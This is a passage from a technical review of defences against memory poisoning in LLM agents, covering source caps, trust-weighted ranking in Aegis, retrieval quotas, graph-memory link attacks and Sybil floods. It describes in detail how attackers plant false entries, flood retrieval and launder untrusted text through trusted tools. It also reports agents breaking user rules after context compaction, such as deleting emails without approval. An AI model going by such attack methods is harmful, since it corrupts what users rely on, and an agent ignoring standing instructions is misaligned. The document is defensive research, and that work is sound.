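A simple safeguard would be to stop *r* from falling below 1/*n*, so that an untrusted claim could never make its own content seem less likely. At exactly 1/*n*, the claim has no effect. At any higher value, enough copies of a claim can still outweigh the other evidence, because the formula treats each copy as independent and multiplies the factors. Even at a factor of 1.1, 93 copies of the €20 claim would outweigh odds of 6,561 to 1.

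Counting repeated claims from one origin only once would remove the benefit of repetition. However, Nous would have to identify which pages share an author, which is hard when an attacker can publish under many names.

### Corrections that the cap rejects

Untrusted sources are sometimes right when trusted ones are out of date. The airline might announce a fee increase to €75 on a public page before the booking system shows it. Singh tested legitimate corrections from low-trust sources and found that the source cap reduced accuracy from 100% to 54%, which means the agent would keep its old belief nearly half the time.

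The rule causes this loss because the cap depends on who made a claim, so a true correction from an unknown page gets the same cap as a false one. Raising the cap would let more corrections through, along with more poison.

The travel agent can avoid this choice for the bag fee by checking the correction with the airline, which takes an extra tool call. For a claim such as "this hotel has become noisy", there may be no authoritative record.

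### False claims that arrive through a trusted tool

The source cap protects the memory only if the system assigns the right source. Singh tested this by passing poisoned content through a trusted tool. The memory scored the content by the tool's reliability instead of the original author's, and attack success returned to 100%. The min rule made no difference because the poisoned content now had both a high provenance score and confident wording.

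For example, a web reader returns text written by strangers. If Nous gives all of that text a reliability of 0.9, each page claiming €20 counts as much as a report from the airline's booking system.

Singh's answer is taint tracking, a security technique that marks untrusted data at its origin and passes the mark on to everything derived from it. A summary of a web page would then keep the page's low reliability, even if a trusted tool had written the summary. Singh describes taint tracking as a requirement but did not build it, so the 0% in the flood test holds only for false claims that reach the memory with their low-trust label intact. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same loss of origin by using the platform's records, rather than the memory's wording, to determine what a memory may authorise.

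The label could also disappear when Nous itself extracts facts, because the language model that does this receives a whole session, which may contain a user's messages, a web page and a tool's reply. For the cap to work, each extracted fact needs the source of the passage it came from. Nous's record of each change includes the old and new probabilities, the time and the supporting text, but its definition has no separate field for the source.

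The experiments use synthetic data and assume correct labels. Real labels can be wrong even when software records the channel accurately, as with the marketing buttons that Microsoft found.

### Attacks outside the flood test

The flood test's 0% result applies only to attempts to overwrite a fact for which the memory already holds four trusted entries. Many of the attacks on assistants that Pulipaka and colleagues tested are different, because the false note may have no true entry to compete with. For example, an article might plant a note that Priya prefers a certain hotel chain when she has never told the assistant anything about hotel chains.

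A probability also doesn't determine which actions an entry may trigger. Nous could store a probability that Priya ordered the €400 payment to the transfer company, but the agent would still need a separate rule about whether she was allowed to order it.

A false value can also reach the model even when Nous rates another value as more probable. Some facts have several true values, such as the cities a person has visited, so Nous lists every past value that was surprising enough when it arrived, rather than only the most probable one. Singh measures surprise in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the value's probability just before the claim. A value with a probability of 1% scores about 6.6 bits, while one with a probability of 90% scores about 0.15.

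A false claim that contradicts a firm belief is therefore among the most surprising that Nous can receive, so the published rule would tend to put it on the list. Nous also searches its records for passages that share words with the question and adds the best matches. In the bag fee example, the memory could assign €60 a confidence of more than 99.9% and still give the model a line that mentions €20, with the attacker's sentence below it as evidence.

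## Ranking memories by source: the Aegis experiment

Nous uses a claim's source to determine how much to trust it. Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents, uses the source to help determine which entries the model receives. Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, the company that makes Aegis, tested this in *Utility Under Attack*, a preprint from August 2026. The main finding is that one of Aegis's default protections had no measurable effect. The company has little reason to invent a result that reflects poorly on its own product, but the result comes from one system and one set of runs.

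Aegis gives each entry a trust level based on the channel it arrived through. The user's messages and the system's configuration count as internal or privileged. Tool results, web pages and text from other agents count as untrusted. A program that writes an entry can claim a lower level for it than the program's own, but not a higher one. For ranking, Aegis converts each level to a number: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system. In the travel agent's store, Priya's chat would get 0.7 and a travel blog 0. The airline's booking tool would also get 0, because its replies are tool results.

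### The screen at the point of writing

Aegis runs up to four checks on an entry's text before storing it. The first examines its length, structure and encoding, and the second looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers. The third applies fixed rules for spotting prompt injection. The fourth, which is optional, uses a language model to classify certain entries, including all those from untrusted sources.

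Karunanidhi measured recall, the share of attacks caught, on direct injections and on 250 indirect ones. He measured false alarms on 339 harmless sentences containing words that detectors tend to associate with attacks. Each row of the table adds one check to those above it.

| Checks in use | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
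| + secrets detector | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| + injection rules | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| + model classifier (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The abstract pairs the recall of 0.832 with the 1.5% false alarm rate, but these figures come from different configurations. The full screen flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences, which is still low compared with the 42.8% that two other detectors flagged.

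Without the classifier, the screen stopped 155 indirect attacks, and the secrets detector caught all of them. Those attacks tried to steal data and contained text that looked like passwords or keys. The rules written to detect injection caught no additional attacks in this set.

### Three false entries for each question

LongMemEval is a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, each with about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. Karunanidhi loaded each question's history into a separate store, with one entry for each exchange between user and assistant, or roughly 250 in all. For each question, Aegis retrieved 15 entries, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those alone, with instructions to say so if they did not contain the answer. GPT-4o graded the answers.

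Without an attack, accuracy was 0.860 on all 500 questions and 0.850 on the 120 chosen for the attack. For each of the 120, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the question and its correct answer, then wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it. In one case, the user had 20 playlists on Spotify and the false entries gave the number as 15. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the corpus. They contained no commands, and Karunanidhi did not try to improve their wording by trial and error.

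Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. A false entry ranked first for every question. False entries filled 20% of the 15 retrieved places, so all three false entries reached the model practically every time.

The attacker is unsophisticated but knows which question the user will ask, and the false entries reuse its key words. Someone who wanted to mislead the travel agent could guess that Priya will ask about bag fees, but not her exact wording. Many tests of defences also assume that the attacker knows the question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned document collections and confirmed that at least eight used poison containing the exact target question.

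However, retrieval may not require an exact copy of the question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front of the poisoned passages in one well-known attack, 93% of the passages were still retrieved for their target question. An attacker who could guess Priya's question only roughly might therefore still get a false entry retrieved, though perhaps not ranked first.

### Why the screen cannot recognise a false fact

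The screen let through all 360 false entries. A sentence stating that the user has 15 playlists has the same form as one stating that the user has 20, and both look like ordinary conversation. As with the planted hotel preference, the error can't be found from the text alone. A filter would need the actual number of playlists, which is what the agent needs the memory for, and a better classifier would have the same problem.

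This argument is stronger than the count of 0 out of 360. According to Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, the product's documentation from May 2026, the default settings leave the model classifier off and flag suspected injections rather than refuse them. *Utility Under Attack* describes the false entries as passing unflagged, but it counts only refusals and does not list the screen's settings for these runs. At least the secrets detector was active, since it refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary exchanges as suspected password leaks, none of them in a session that contained an answer.

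A filter could use the existing memory as its outside evidence, but whether this works depends on how it uses that memory. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that scores a new fact higher if it connects to people and things already in the store. The filter rejected none of 122 planted false facts, and three after repairs. All the false facts named things the store already contained, but only 53% of the correct answers did. The filter therefore scored a false statement about familiar things above a true one that mentioned something for the first time.

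Comparing each new fact with the stored fact it contradicted would have been more useful. That would show that one entry gives 15 playlists and another gives 20, but the system would need further evidence, such as the entries' sources, to tell which is right.

### How much similarity a trust level can outweigh

Aegis brings in the source at retrieval. It first fetches more entries than it needs by similarity, then ranks them by a weighted sum:

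score = *w*ₛ · similarity + *w*ₜ · trust + other terms

The other terms cover an entry's age, past usefulness and provenance details. By default, *w*ₛ is 0.60 and *w*ₜ is 0.15.

Suppose an untrusted entry *U* competes with a trusted entry *T*, and the other terms are equal. *U* ranks higher if

*w*ₛ · sim(*U*) + *w*ₜ · trust(*U*) > *w*ₛ · sim(*T*) + *w*ₜ · trust(*T*)

Moving the trust terms to the right, the similarity terms to the left, and dividing by *w*ₛ gives

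sim(*U*) − sim(*T*) > *w*ₜ · (trust(*T*) − trust(*U*)) / *w*ₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted entry needs to overcome its lower trust level. The sentence introducing this formula in *Utility Under Attack* reverses the inequality, but the paper's diagram has it right.

The difference in trust between an internal and an untrusted entry is 0.7, so the default margin is 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries were 0.32 more similar to the question than the genuine evidence, which easily exceeded this margin. Karunanidhi then raised *w*ₜ to 0.35 and lowered *w*ₛ to 0.45. Both changes widen the margin, which becomes 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 ≈ 0.544.

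Suppose the travel agent is looking up which seat Priya prefers. She once mentioned preferring the aisle in a chat about something else, but the agent's memory also holds an entry planted through a hostile web page, worded like the question, that says she prefers the window. The similarity scores are invented, with the same gap of 0.32.

| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Default score | Score with higher trust weight |
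|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's chat: aisle | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.300 + 0.105 = 0.405 | 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.470 |
| Web page: window | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 + 0 = 0.492 | 0.369 + 0 = 0.369 |

The false entry ranks first with the default weights and second with the others. The experiment followed the same pattern.

| Condition | Accuracy | Poison in retrieved text | Questions with poison ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
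| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, default weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, higher trust weight | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The default weights produced two more correct answers than no defence, a difference that chance easily explains (*p* = 0.80). They pushed the false entries out of first place for 13% of the questions, but all three false entries were usually still among the 15 that the model read. With the higher trust weight, the model answered 57 questions correctly instead of 36, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0015).

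The margin depends on which two trust levels compete. If the hostile entry had arrived through a channel labelled "unknown", the difference in trust would have been only 0.2. The margin would then have been 0.05 with the default weights and about 0.16 with the higher trust weight, so a gain of 0.32 would have exceeded both. The same formula, with different numbers, would apply to any system that adds a fixed bonus for the source, as FluctlightDB appears to do for verified sources.

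### When honest entries are untrusted

In the first test, every untrusted entry was false and every internal entry was genuine, so the trust level alone could have separated true from false, which it would not do in practice. Karunanidhi built two more corpora to check this and recorded in advance what the margin formula predicted for them.

In the first of these, Corpus M, he marked 18.7% of the entries as untrusted although they were harmless, then added the same 360 false entries, so about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. Accuracy was 0.317 without the trust term and 0.700 with the higher trust weight, so the trust term could help even when most of the entries it penalised were harmless. (The 0.317 matches the result for the default weights in the first test by coincidence.)

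Part of the improvement came from how the corpus was built. None of the harmless untrusted entries contained evidence needed for an answer, so the penalty removed distractors (entries that resemble the question but do not help answer it). Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

The distractors may not explain the whole improvement. Before the penalty, the harmless untrusted entries took up only 6.56% of the retrieved text. In the first test, the same weight had given an accuracy of only 0.475 against the same poison. The published results for Corpus M omit how much poison stayed in the retrieved text, which might have explained the difference.

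Corpus N contained no false entries. Karunanidhi marked the evidence that answered each question as untrusted and left the rest marked as internal. Without the trust term, accuracy was 0.858. With the higher trust weight, none of the needed evidence reached the model, and accuracy was 0.042, or five correct answers out of 120.

In about 96% of cases, the model responded that it did not have the answer. For many purposes, that is better than a confident false answer. But an attacker could cause this failure by getting true information stored through an untrusted channel, and a cautious developer could cause it accidentally by marking a reliable data feed as untrusted.

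Corpus N is an extreme case, since few agents would get all their evidence from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss would be proportional, so an agent that got a tenth of its evidence from such sources would be unable to answer about a tenth of the questions it otherwise could. For the travel agent, those could include most questions about fees, opening hours and visa rules.

#### Why a lower score becomes exclusion

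With the higher trust weight, an internal entry gets 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points for its source. Similarity adds at most 0.45 points, for a perfect match. An internal entry with a similarity above about 0.456 therefore outranks any untrusted entry, even one that matches the question perfectly.

For example, a web page with the correct bag fee and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.405. An old chat in which Priya complained about a lost suitcase has a similarity of only 0.40 and contains nothing about fees, but it ranks higher because it scores 0.180 + 0.245 = 0.425.

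One such chat would not keep the fee from the model, because the model receives 15 entries. But a store of 250 entries about one person's life will often contain 15 internal entries that are vaguely related to a question. The penalty then removes every untrusted entry, even though the formula appears only to rank trusted ones higher.

Ranking by source is a poor filter for attacks. The higher trust weight lowers every untrusted entry in the ranking as much as subtracting 0.544 from its similarity would. A poisoned entry that starts 0.32 above the genuine evidence ends up 0.224 below it. Genuine evidence from a web page, which lacks that initial advantage, ends up 0.544 below where it would have ranked as an internal entry. This probably explains why, with the higher trust weight, false entries still filled 8.8% of the retrieved text in the first test, more than one place in 15, while the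 genuine untrusted entries in the other two corpora disappeared completely.

### Whether any weight could work

Karunanidhi concludes that an added trust term has no usable setting under the conditions tested. He argues that any weight strong enough to stop an attacker who can imitate the question would also shut out untrusted content in general. He tested only two settings, one too weak and one too strong, so the measurements alone cannot rule out a usable setting between them.

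The formula alone supports part of his claim. Every untrusted entry loses the same number of points, so the penalty cannot change the order of untrusted entries. If a hostile page matches the question better than an honest page does, and the other terms are equal, the hostile page ranks higher at every weight, so no weight can drop it and keep the honest one. Changing the number assigned to untrusted entries would not help either. Raising it from 0 to 0.35 would halve the margin, which a lower weight could also do.

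An intermediate setting might still provide a smaller benefit. With *w*ₛ at 0.60 and *w*ₜ at 0.30, the margin would be 0.35, just above the attacker's gain in similarity, so genuine internal evidence would usually rank ahead of the poison. If the store contained few related internal entries, honest untrusted evidence might also stay in the top 15 when there was no attack. The poison would probably often reach the model as well, so the benefit would depend on how the model handles conflicting entries. The published figures don't show whether such a setting would be useful, because they include the attacker's gain but not the distribution of the other entries' similarities.

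That spread depends on the embedding model, and Karunanidhi used only one. If relevant entries stood out more clearly, an untrusted one could be penalised and still be retrieved. Results can also depend on the retrieval method. *MemPoison* compared two methods on the Mem0 memory system. In all six settings tested, using embeddings alone led to less corrupted behaviour under attack, and higher accuracy without an attack, than combining embeddings with keyword matching. Quantify Labs describes a similar combined search as part of Aegis, but Karunanidhi's experiment searched by meaning alone.

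More detailed source labels would also weaken the argument, because the penalty would no longer be the same for every outside source. If the airline's booking system had a trust value of 0.6 instead of 0, its report of the bag fee would be at only a small disadvantage to an internal entry, while an unknown blogger's page would still face the full penalty. More detailed labels would not help honest websites that the operator has never assessed.

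The claim applies only to designs that add trust to similarity. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) instead filters entries by what they may be used for before ranking them. In tests with two models, it stored hostile entries in 38.0% and 57.6% of attacks, but they entered the retrieved text in only 1.1% and 2.8%. Karunanidhi also suggests limiting how many retrieved entries may be untrusted, but he has not built or tested this.

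Another approach is to show the model both sides of a conflict. Khan and colleagues did this with a group of model agents that debated each question. In one version, the agents received only the claim selected by the memory system. In the other, they received all the competing claims, with each claim's writer and trust score. Showing the conflict reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122. It also raised the answers' average overlap with the correct ones from 0.116 to 0.456, on a scale from 0 to 1.

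Ranking entries by trust score had no measurable effect in the same study. This gives limited support to Karunanidhi's scepticism, because the scores depended heavily on how well a fact fitted the store. The study also used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. In addition, a debate gives agents more opportunity to notice a conflict than the single answer in the Aegis test.

### What attack success rate leaves out

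Attack success rate measures only how often attacks succeed, so a memory that retrieves nothing does very well because it never supplies the false answer. The hospital agent whose filter rejected every candidate entry would look equally well protected. On Corpus N, the defence made the memory almost useless, but there is no attack success rate to report because the corpus contained no attack.

Utility retained measures what the user still gets:

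utility retained = accuracy under the tested condition / accuracy with no attack and no defence

In the first Aegis test, the undefended memory retained 0.300 / 0.850 ≈ 35% of its usefulness under attack. The defended memory retained 37% with the default weights and 56% with the higher trust weight. In Corpus N, where the needed evidence is untrusted, turning on the defence left the memory with 0.042 / 0.858, or about 5%, of its usefulness.

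The measure can also detect damage that an attacker did not specifically intend. False entries may crowd out evidence without convincing the model. If the model then replies that it doesn't know, the attack counts as a failure, but the user still doesn't get the answer.

Work on document retrieval shows the same trade-off. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compared several defences under the same conditions. Two of them, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, would look mildly helpful if only attack success were reported, because they lowered it from 57.6% to 51.2%, but they also lowered accuracy without an attack to 21.6%.

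Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would actually use, so an operator cannot tell how much harmless text the defence would remove. Expense is a weak excuse for omitting this rate, at least for tests like these, since Karunanidhi's runs on the two extra corpora cost $11.22 in model fees.

Utility retained counts all wrong answers equally. Karunanidhi reports no attack success rate, so the 35% does not show how often the model repeated the attacker's answer and how often it gave none. An operator needs both measures to tell these failures apart, because their consequences can differ. If the travel agent fails to find a bag fee, Priya might have to spend a minute on the airline's website, but if it accepts a false payee, her company could lose €400.

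## Retrieval quotas and the flooding of context

Karunanidhi suggests replacing the trust weight in Aegis with a retrieval quota, which would limit how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources. An attacker could not get past this limit by making a false entry more similar to the question. But a large volume of text can harm an agent in several ways, and a quota mainly keeps untrusted entries from crowding the top-k set.

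| Kind of flooding | What fills up | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the store | The memory database | Older entries that the system deletes to make room |
| Crowding the top-k set | The *k* places for retrieved entries | Relevant entries that rank lower |
| Overrunning the context window | The prompt | Earlier instructions that the software cuts or summarises |

Filling the store does the most damage when the system deletes entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, notes that some memory designs delete older entries in favour of newer ones. If the travel agent's store had room for 1,000 entries and dropped the oldest first, 1,000 new entries from web pages would erase everything Priya had told it. A retrieval quota cannot bring back deleted entries, so the operator would also need a storage limit, such as a rule that new entries from a source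 can replace only that source's old ones.

An attacker can fill the top-k set with very little text. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) attacked a collection of 100,000 documents with small batches of documents that all resembled one chosen question. Each document took one of the ten retrieved places, so ten documents filled them all. When the researchers wrote the documents as ordinary text and had a model answer from them, it repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions. The size of the collection hardly matters, because the attacker only has to outrank documents close to the chosen question.

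The attack targeted a document collection, not an agent's memory, and the attacker knew the embedding model and the defence. Still, the result shows why screening new entries is a poor substitute for a quota. The best classifier the researchers trained to detect attack documents on arrival caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, because the batch looked like a legitimate upload on a niche subject. They note that verifying the source's identity avoids this limit, but that open channels such as wikis and crawled web pages usually have no way to check it.

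### Instructions lost to summaries

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that when an agent compacts its history into a summary, anything the summary omits is unavailable to the model for the rest of the session. Compaction can therefore remove a safety rule even when there is no attacker.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, then a long run of harmless work, and finally a request that would break the rule. The seven models tested never broke the rule while it was fully visible in context, but they broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. Among five of the models that were checked further, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped it.

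When an attacker added bulk text, the violation rate was 26%, no higher than with ordinary compaction. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, bulk text raised the rate from 4% to 19%. The summaries in these tests were very short. When Chen varied the summary length limit in a separate test, the violation rate fell from 28% at 15 words to 7% at 300 words.

Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry and by 50 when it was a user's standing instruction. The travel agent would therefore keep the €800 approval rule in its system prompt, but could lose Priya's request not to book anything until she had confirmed her dates.

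Developers may not notice such losses in ordinary tests. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction barely changed task scores for models with very large context windows. In real coding sessions, though, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that summaries kept at most 28.6% of the side conditions users had set in a collection of real coding tasks. In one of its examples, an agent deletes ten emails without the approval its user had asked for.

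A retrieval quota helps only a little here, because much of the text in a long session comes from tools and conversation. Chen's remedy is to reinsert the rule word for word after every compaction, which in effect reserves space for it. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in the main test.

### More retrieved text, fewer correct answers

Extra text can lower accuracy even when everything fits in the context window. *Slipstream* (2026), a study of compaction, cites losses of 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, although all the relevant information was present.

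Karunanidhi found a similar pattern in Aegis without any poisoned entries. On questions that require combining facts from several chats, accuracy fell from 0.742 at *k* = 15 to 0.677 at *k* = 30 and 0.613 at *k* = 50. If Aegis had been failing to find the evidence, retrieving more entries should have helped. He concludes that the model counted plausible but irrelevant entries.

The evidence is limited. *Utility Under Attack* does not give the number of questions, but the three figures match 23, 21 and 19 correct answers out of 31. A difference of four questions could easily be due to chance.

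A larger *k* can also let in false entries that rank below the first few. In the hospital experiment by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, the attack succeeded more often as the agent retrieved more entries, and its success rate reached 38% on GPT-4o mini with ten entries. But in the Aegis attack, the false entries already ranked near the top, so a larger *k* would have diluted them with other text.

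### A quota, step by step

A system could apply a quota to *k* places as follows.

1. Exclude entries that the agent may not use for this request, such as another user's preferences.
2. Group the remaining entries by trust level, search each group separately, and rank its entries by similarity. Drop entries below a minimum similarity.
3. Give a reserved number of places to the best trusted entries.
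4. Fill the other places from all groups in order of similarity. Skip an untrusted entry if its group has reached its cap or its writer has reached a smaller cap.
5. If no eligible entries remain, leave the unused places empty.

The separate searches in step 2 matter because if the system took the ten most similar entries first and then applied a cap of three, a flood that filled all ten places would leave the model with three false entries and nothing else. *SAFE-Mem* also filters before ranking, and an entry that does not qualify for one request stays in memory for others.

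In step 4, "writer" has to mean the original author, because otherwise everything a web-reading tool saves would count as the work of one writer. The system should also limit the length of each entry, since one entry could contain an entire page. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, includes a defence that cuts entries to 80 characters before storage. The TagusCar recommendation has 78 characters, so it would still be stored in full.

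Leaving places empty is better than filling them, because more untrusted entries would defeat the cap and barely relevant trusted entries would add distractors.

In the following example, which uses invented entries and scores, Priya asks about the airline's bag fee. The context has five places for retrieved entries, two of them reserved for trusted ones. At most two untrusted entries may appear, with no more than one per writer, and the minimum similarity is 0.50.

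| Entry | Group | Similarity | Top five by similarity | With the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, page 1: the fee is €20 | Untrusted | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Blog, page 2: the fee is €20 | Untrusted | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| Blog, page 3: the fee is €20 | Untrusted | 0.93 | Yes | No |
| Airline's public page: the fee is €60 | Untrusted | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Priya: "I always take one cabin bag." | Trusted | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
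| Company: bag fees up to €70 are refundable | Trusted | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Priya: complaint about a lost suitcase | Trusted | 0.40 | No | No |

With the quota, the model sees each fee once, along with the company's rule, and the fifth place stays empty.

### How many places an attacker can get

Let *c* be the cap on the untrusted group, *w* the cap per writer, and *m* the number of untrusted identities the attacker controls. The attacker then gets at most

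min(*c*, *w* × *m*)

places. In the example, one blog gets min(2, 1 × 1) = 1. An attacker with fifty identities still gets only 2.

The bound holds only if the labels are correct and the attacker controls no trusted source. It limits how many false entries enter the model's context, whereas the source cap in Nous limits how much weight each false claim gets. Even with both limits, some of the remaining entries may be false.

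A quota can also reduce the number of false pages needed to crowd out accurate pages from untrusted sources. Suppose the blogger publishes the second page under another name. The two false pages now take both untrusted places, and the airline's page, which ranks lower, drops out. Every fee in the model's context is then €20. Without the quota, the airline's page, which gives the fee as €60, would have stayed in the top five despite the two false pages.

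Still, keeping false entries to a minority helps defences that compare answers from different passages. Pathak and Sharma note that RobustRAG assumes poisoned passages are a minority, which is false when a flood of them fills all ten places. A cap below half of the filled places would restore that condition.

### The proposal applied to the Aegis data

Searches of recent preprints for quotas on untrusted content, per-source caps and memory flooding found no direct test of a retrieval quota on an agent's memory under attack. The closest work, *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, reserved places for the current user's preferences but did not test this design against an attacker.

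Karunanidhi's published figures allow a rough estimate, not his own, of what a quota would have done in Aegis. It assumes that trusted entries fill the places freed by the cap.

| Cap on untrusted entries | False entries among the 15 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 3 (20%) | 0.300, as measured without a defence |
| 2 | 2 (13%) | Unknown |
| 1 | 1 (7%) | Unknown |
| 0 | 0 | About 0.850, as measured without an attack |

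The attack supplied three false entries per question, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would still admit a false claim. With the higher trust weight, false entries took up an average of about 1.3 places per question, and accuracy was only 0.475. That suggests one false entry could do a lot of harm, but the average may combine some questions with three false entries and others with none.

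A cap of zero looks ideal in this test only because every untrusted entry was false. In Corpus M, harmless untrusted entries also took up about one place in 15. A cap of three would probably have removed that harmless entry and kept the three false ones, because they ranked higher.

In Corpus N, where the needed evidence was untrusted and there was no attack, untrusted entries filled 50.67% of the retrieved text, or about 7.6 places. A cap of three would have removed about 60% of them, which is much better than the higher trust weight, which removed them all. With the cap, the agent might still answer a question that depends on one fact but fail on one that requires a count across several chats. In the benchmark, 133 of the 500 questions span several chats.

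Karunanidhi argues that a quota "cannot drive genuine evidence to zero". That is plausible for Corpus N as he built it, but he did not test untrusted evidence and false entries together. If three false entries outranked the untrusted evidence, they would take every place under a cap of three. A cap of one per writer would help if all three came from the same writer, but not if they came from three different writers.

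#### When a cap excludes needed evidence

A cap on outside entries is a problem when the answer depends on more of them than the cap allows. If Priya asks which of five airlines has the lowest bag fee, and each fee comes from a different website, a cap of three leaves out two airlines, and the agent could recommend one whose fee isn't the lowest. A cap per writer causes a similar problem if one airline lists its fees and exceptions on separate pages.

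The cap should therefore depend on the task. The travel agent could allow many web entries when it compares fares and none when it looks up where to send a payment.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested the equivalent of a zero cap on user-generated pages by blocking them in Co-STORM, an agent that writes research reports. The average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26, although such pages had made up 2.1 of the 12.5 web addresses retrieved per query. The researchers caution that their quality measures are not very sensitive to the choice of sources. Blocking these pages would also reduce quality more for questions such as whether a hotel has become noisy, where guests' posts may be the only evidence.

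### Steering the selection without supplying an entry

A quota counts retrieved entries by who wrote them. But in a graph memory, someone can change what the agent retrieves even if none of their own entries are retrieved. A graph memory links each entry to the people, places and other things it mentions. HippoRAG2, for example, starts from the things named in a question, passes scores along the links and retrieves the entries with the highest scores.

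*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that one writer can add links that make an irrelevant record rank above the correct one. Both records can be genuine entries by a trusted writer, so checking who wrote the retrieved entries reveals nothing wrong.

Discarding retrieved records that lie close to suspicious links is an obvious repair, but it can leave the agent with fewer correct records than no defence would. In a test on conversations between two people, one speaker was treated as the attacker and the other as the victim. When the attack promoted one wrong record, the correct record reached the agent for 50% of questions with no defence and for only 17% with a filter that removed records within two links of a suspicious one. The filter was given the exact set of hostile links, but the attacker had attached them beside the victim's own records,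 so the filter discarded those records too.

Fei and colleagues propose the own-records rule instead. When the system searches on behalf of one person, a link written by someone else affects the ranking only if it touches one of that writer's own records. The rule applies before the system selects records, and all records remain available. Under attack, the correct record reached the agent for about 59% of questions, almost exactly as often as when the researchers deleted the hostile links by hand. The rule did not reduce retrieval quality when there was no attack, whereas refusing everything the other speaker wrote reduced recall by 17.9 percentage points.

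Repetition can have a similar effect. Graphiti, another graph memory, has a setting that ranks facts by how often people mention them. In the experiment, the other speaker resubmitted a few of the victim's own facts, which crowded out the correct one. The agent had previously answered 66 questions correctly, and it now got 70% of them wrong. The researchers had chosen questions where ten or fewer resubmissions would be enough, so this is not the rate for all questions. A quota on entries by author would not have helped, because the entries that displaced the correct fact were the victim's own. Counting a mention only if it came from the victim or the fact's original writer prevented all but one of the wrong answers.

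The team also tested a cap closer to a quota, which limited each writer's share of the links leaving any one person or thing. It helped considerably against one of six attack patterns and made almost no difference against another. Against the other four, the system selected the correct record slightly less often than with no defence.

A limit on candidates can itself help an attacker. Mem0's graph search takes at most 100 relations and then ranks them. In the tests, an attacker who added 100 or more relations pushed the correct one out of that pool for half of the questions, so a quota applied afterwards could not have restored it.

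Fei and colleagues prove the own-records rule's guarantee only for the PageRank method that HippoRAG2 uses, and they tested the rule on two of the five systems they attacked. A writer who attaches thousands of records to the subjects of a question can still push out the correct record for up to 9.7% of questions. The guarantee applies to each writer separately, and the researchers leave the problem of attackers with many identities to future work.

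### One attacker under many names

In a Sybil attack, one person pretends to be many. Under a retrieval quota, each new identity the system accepts can give the attacker another place in the context, until the group cap applies. Using several names also makes a false claim look independently confirmed.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested whether varying the wording of poisoned passages makes an attack more effective on general knowledge questions. They gave a model ten passages, of which six supported a false answer, two supported the correct one and two were filler. When the six were near-copies of each other, the model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of 500 questions. When the six were worded differently, this rose to 22.8%.

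With near-copies, however, the model gave 16.4% correct answers, slightly fewer than the 19.2% with varied wording. It more often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer, so the attack success rate would make the near-copies look much less damaging than they were.

A filter that compared the words in the passages caught all the groups of near-copies but none of the varied groups. Comparing embeddings caught 85.8% of the varied groups and wrongly matched 1.8% of harmless pairs on the same topic. A system can therefore remove near-copies, but it cannot rely on wording to tell whether six passages have one author. In ordinary retrieval, where the researchers did not fix the places, the false passages took about four of the ten places.

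#### MemShield

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for coordinated entries in the metadata instead. Their system, developed at Samsung Semiconductor India Research, examines the whole retrieved set and calculates three numbers from 0 to 1:

- the share of entry pairs written close together in time
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the largest share of entries that came from the same context, such as one session

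In the MemShield example, three of four retrieved entries came from one writer in one session, within four seconds. Three of the six possible pairs were close in time, so the timing measure was 0.50. The writer measure was 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, and the context measure was 3/4 = 0.75. A weighted combination of the three exceeded the alarm threshold, so MemShield flagged the set without calling a language model.

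Across 48 test configurations, these measures caught 99% of poisoned sets, while a language model that judged entries one by one caught 38%. Detection fell to 73% when the attacker used different writer names and to 47% when the attacker evaded all three measures. The system is not designed to detect a single false entry because it relies on signs of coordination between entries.

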